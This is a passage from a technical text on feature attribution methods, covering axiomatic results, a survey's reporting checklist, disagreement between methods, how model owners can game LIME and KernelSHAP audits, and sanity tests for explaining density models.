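Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider any method that satisfies completeness for a fixed baseline x′, linearity, and the rule that unused features get zero. For a smooth function, they prove that the attribution of feature j must be

(x_j − x′_j) · ∂f/∂x_j + a remainder

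where the remainder is the method's attribution for the curved part of the function. If small changes to the function cause only small changes in the attributions, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the strongest curvature. For a nearly linear function, all such methods therefore give almost the same answer as gradient times input, with the distance from the baseline in place of the input. They suggest that known faults of that method, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to the others.

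The result is much less informative for strongly curved functions. For f(x) = x² with input 1 and baseline 0, gradient times input gives 2 while completeness requires 1, so the remainder is −1. The bound on the remainder is also very loose for images, which have thousands of features.

Their alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition. It starts with the simplest functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and the user decides what attribution each feature should get for every box. Any continuous function is approximately a weighted sum of such boxes, so these decisions determine its attributions too:

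φ_j(x) = ∫ f(y) dμ_{j,x}(y)

The user chooses the measure μ_{j,x}, which specifies how much each region of the input space counts when we explain feature j at input x. In the introductory example, which has two features between 0 and 1, the attribution of x_1 is the average output when x_1 keeps its value and x_2 varies uniformly.

At the input (1, 0.5), the function f = x_1 then gets attributions of 1 and 0.5. The second feature gets 0.5, the average output, even though it has no effect on the function. Subtracting that average, which the framework allows because the measures can be negative, gives 0.5 and 0. The framework makes this choice explicit but leaves it to the user. For a network of ReLU units, it also gives an exact formula, a weighted sum of the network's outputs at one point in each region where the network is linear.

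*Local Additive Feature Attribution* comes to a similar conclusion from a survey of existing methods: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." It traces their differences to five choices:

- the value function
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs
- the rule for passing a quantity back through the network.

Not every method uses all five. The survey proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies report these assumptions along with their heatmaps. A caption such as "integrated gradients of the horse logit minus the cow logit, straight path from a black image" would prevent some of the misreadings described earlier, but reporting an assumption doesn't show that it suits the question. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what users can infer from methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which meet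 its requirements. The survey wrongly describes the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Disagreement and deliberate deception

Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. According to the same survey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Conflicting explanations can both be correct, since a derivative and a contribution can rank features differently. But a doctor who sees two conflicting heatmaps without captions cannot tell which one answers her question.

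A model's owner can exploit these choices to hide what the model does. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on altered copies of an input that are often unrealistic, so a dishonest lender could add a detector for them. The lender's system would then apply a rule that uses the applicant's sex to real applications, and a harmless rule based on income to anything that looks altered. Hardly any of the thousands of copies that LIME uses would match a real application, so LIME's linear model would describe the harmless rule.

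KernelSHAP has to match the output for the real application exactly, so it cannot miss the hidden rule completely. But if the detector catches every partly altered copy, the hidden rule's effect appears only when all features are known or none are. The Shapley formula then divides that effect equally among all the features, so with 20 features, sex gets a twentieth of it, the same as postcode. The rule would be harder to hide from conditional values, because their copies resemble real applications, and from an auditor who changed sex and every column related to it together.

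Changing the network itself can also make attributions misleading. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite researchers who fine-tuned a network to make its saliency maps unreliable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps with little change to the predictions. An attribution that the model's owner supplies is therefore weak evidence in an audit.

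### Do explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation that conveys how a model works should help people predict what the model will do. A controlled study would test this by showing one group inputs and outputs and another group the same cases with explanations, then asking both groups to predict the model's output for a changed input. The explanations should be hidden during these predictions, because a heatmap explaining the output can reveal it.

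Bilodeau and colleagues ran a version of this test with a fixed rule in place of a person. A person might do better than the rule by using background knowledge, or worse by trusting a plausible picture. The study of dog classifiers and the audit with human analysts, described earlier, did not test whether participants could predict the model's next output. But in the audit, conditional Shapley values made the analysts more confident but no more accurate, so asking people whether an explanation feels helpful is a poor substitute for measuring what they can do with it.

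### Which tests work for log-probability?

Weight randomization also works for a density model, by comparing attributions of log p(x) before and after randomizing the weights. Label shuffling has no exact counterpart because there are no labels, but one could shuffle each feature separately across the training examples, which keeps each feature's distribution and removes the relations between features. For the two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley values of the squared distance at (2, 0) are 12.5 and 8.5. After training on the shuffled data, they should be 4 and 0. An explanation that stayed the same would not depend on the learned correlation.

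Deletion curves also work for text that a language model generates from a prompt. We can remove a sentence from the prompt and measure how much the log-probability of the answer changes. They work less well for the log-probability of a whole configuration, because a grey patch can make an image more probable whether or not it covers something important. If we instead leave a word out by summing the probabilities over all its possible values, the probability can never fall. For continuous features, leaving one out also changes the units, so a density over 100 features can't be compared with one over 99. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon's test for anomaly scores avoids this by removing features from the distance calculation.

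ROAR has no good counterpart for density models. If half the pixels in every training image are set to the same constant, a retrained density model can put unlimited density on that value, so its log-likelihood rises no matter how important the pixels were. One could instead measure how well the retrained model detects labelled anomalies, but that tests anomaly detection rather than log p(x).

Synthetic data are more useful here because researchers can sample from a distribution whose interactions they know, as Tubiana and colleagues did with model proteins. They can then check whether an explanation identifies the right interactions. However, they cannot use the data to decide how to divide an interaction between two features, because even the exact distribution does not determine the division.

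Bilodeau and colleagues' argument also applies to densities. On a bounded range, subtracting a constant turns each of the models A, B and C into a log-density without changing the attributions. So when a feature has an attribution of 1, increasing it slightly may make the configuration either more or less probable. Direct queries still work, because comparing the energies of two configurations does not require the normalizing constant.
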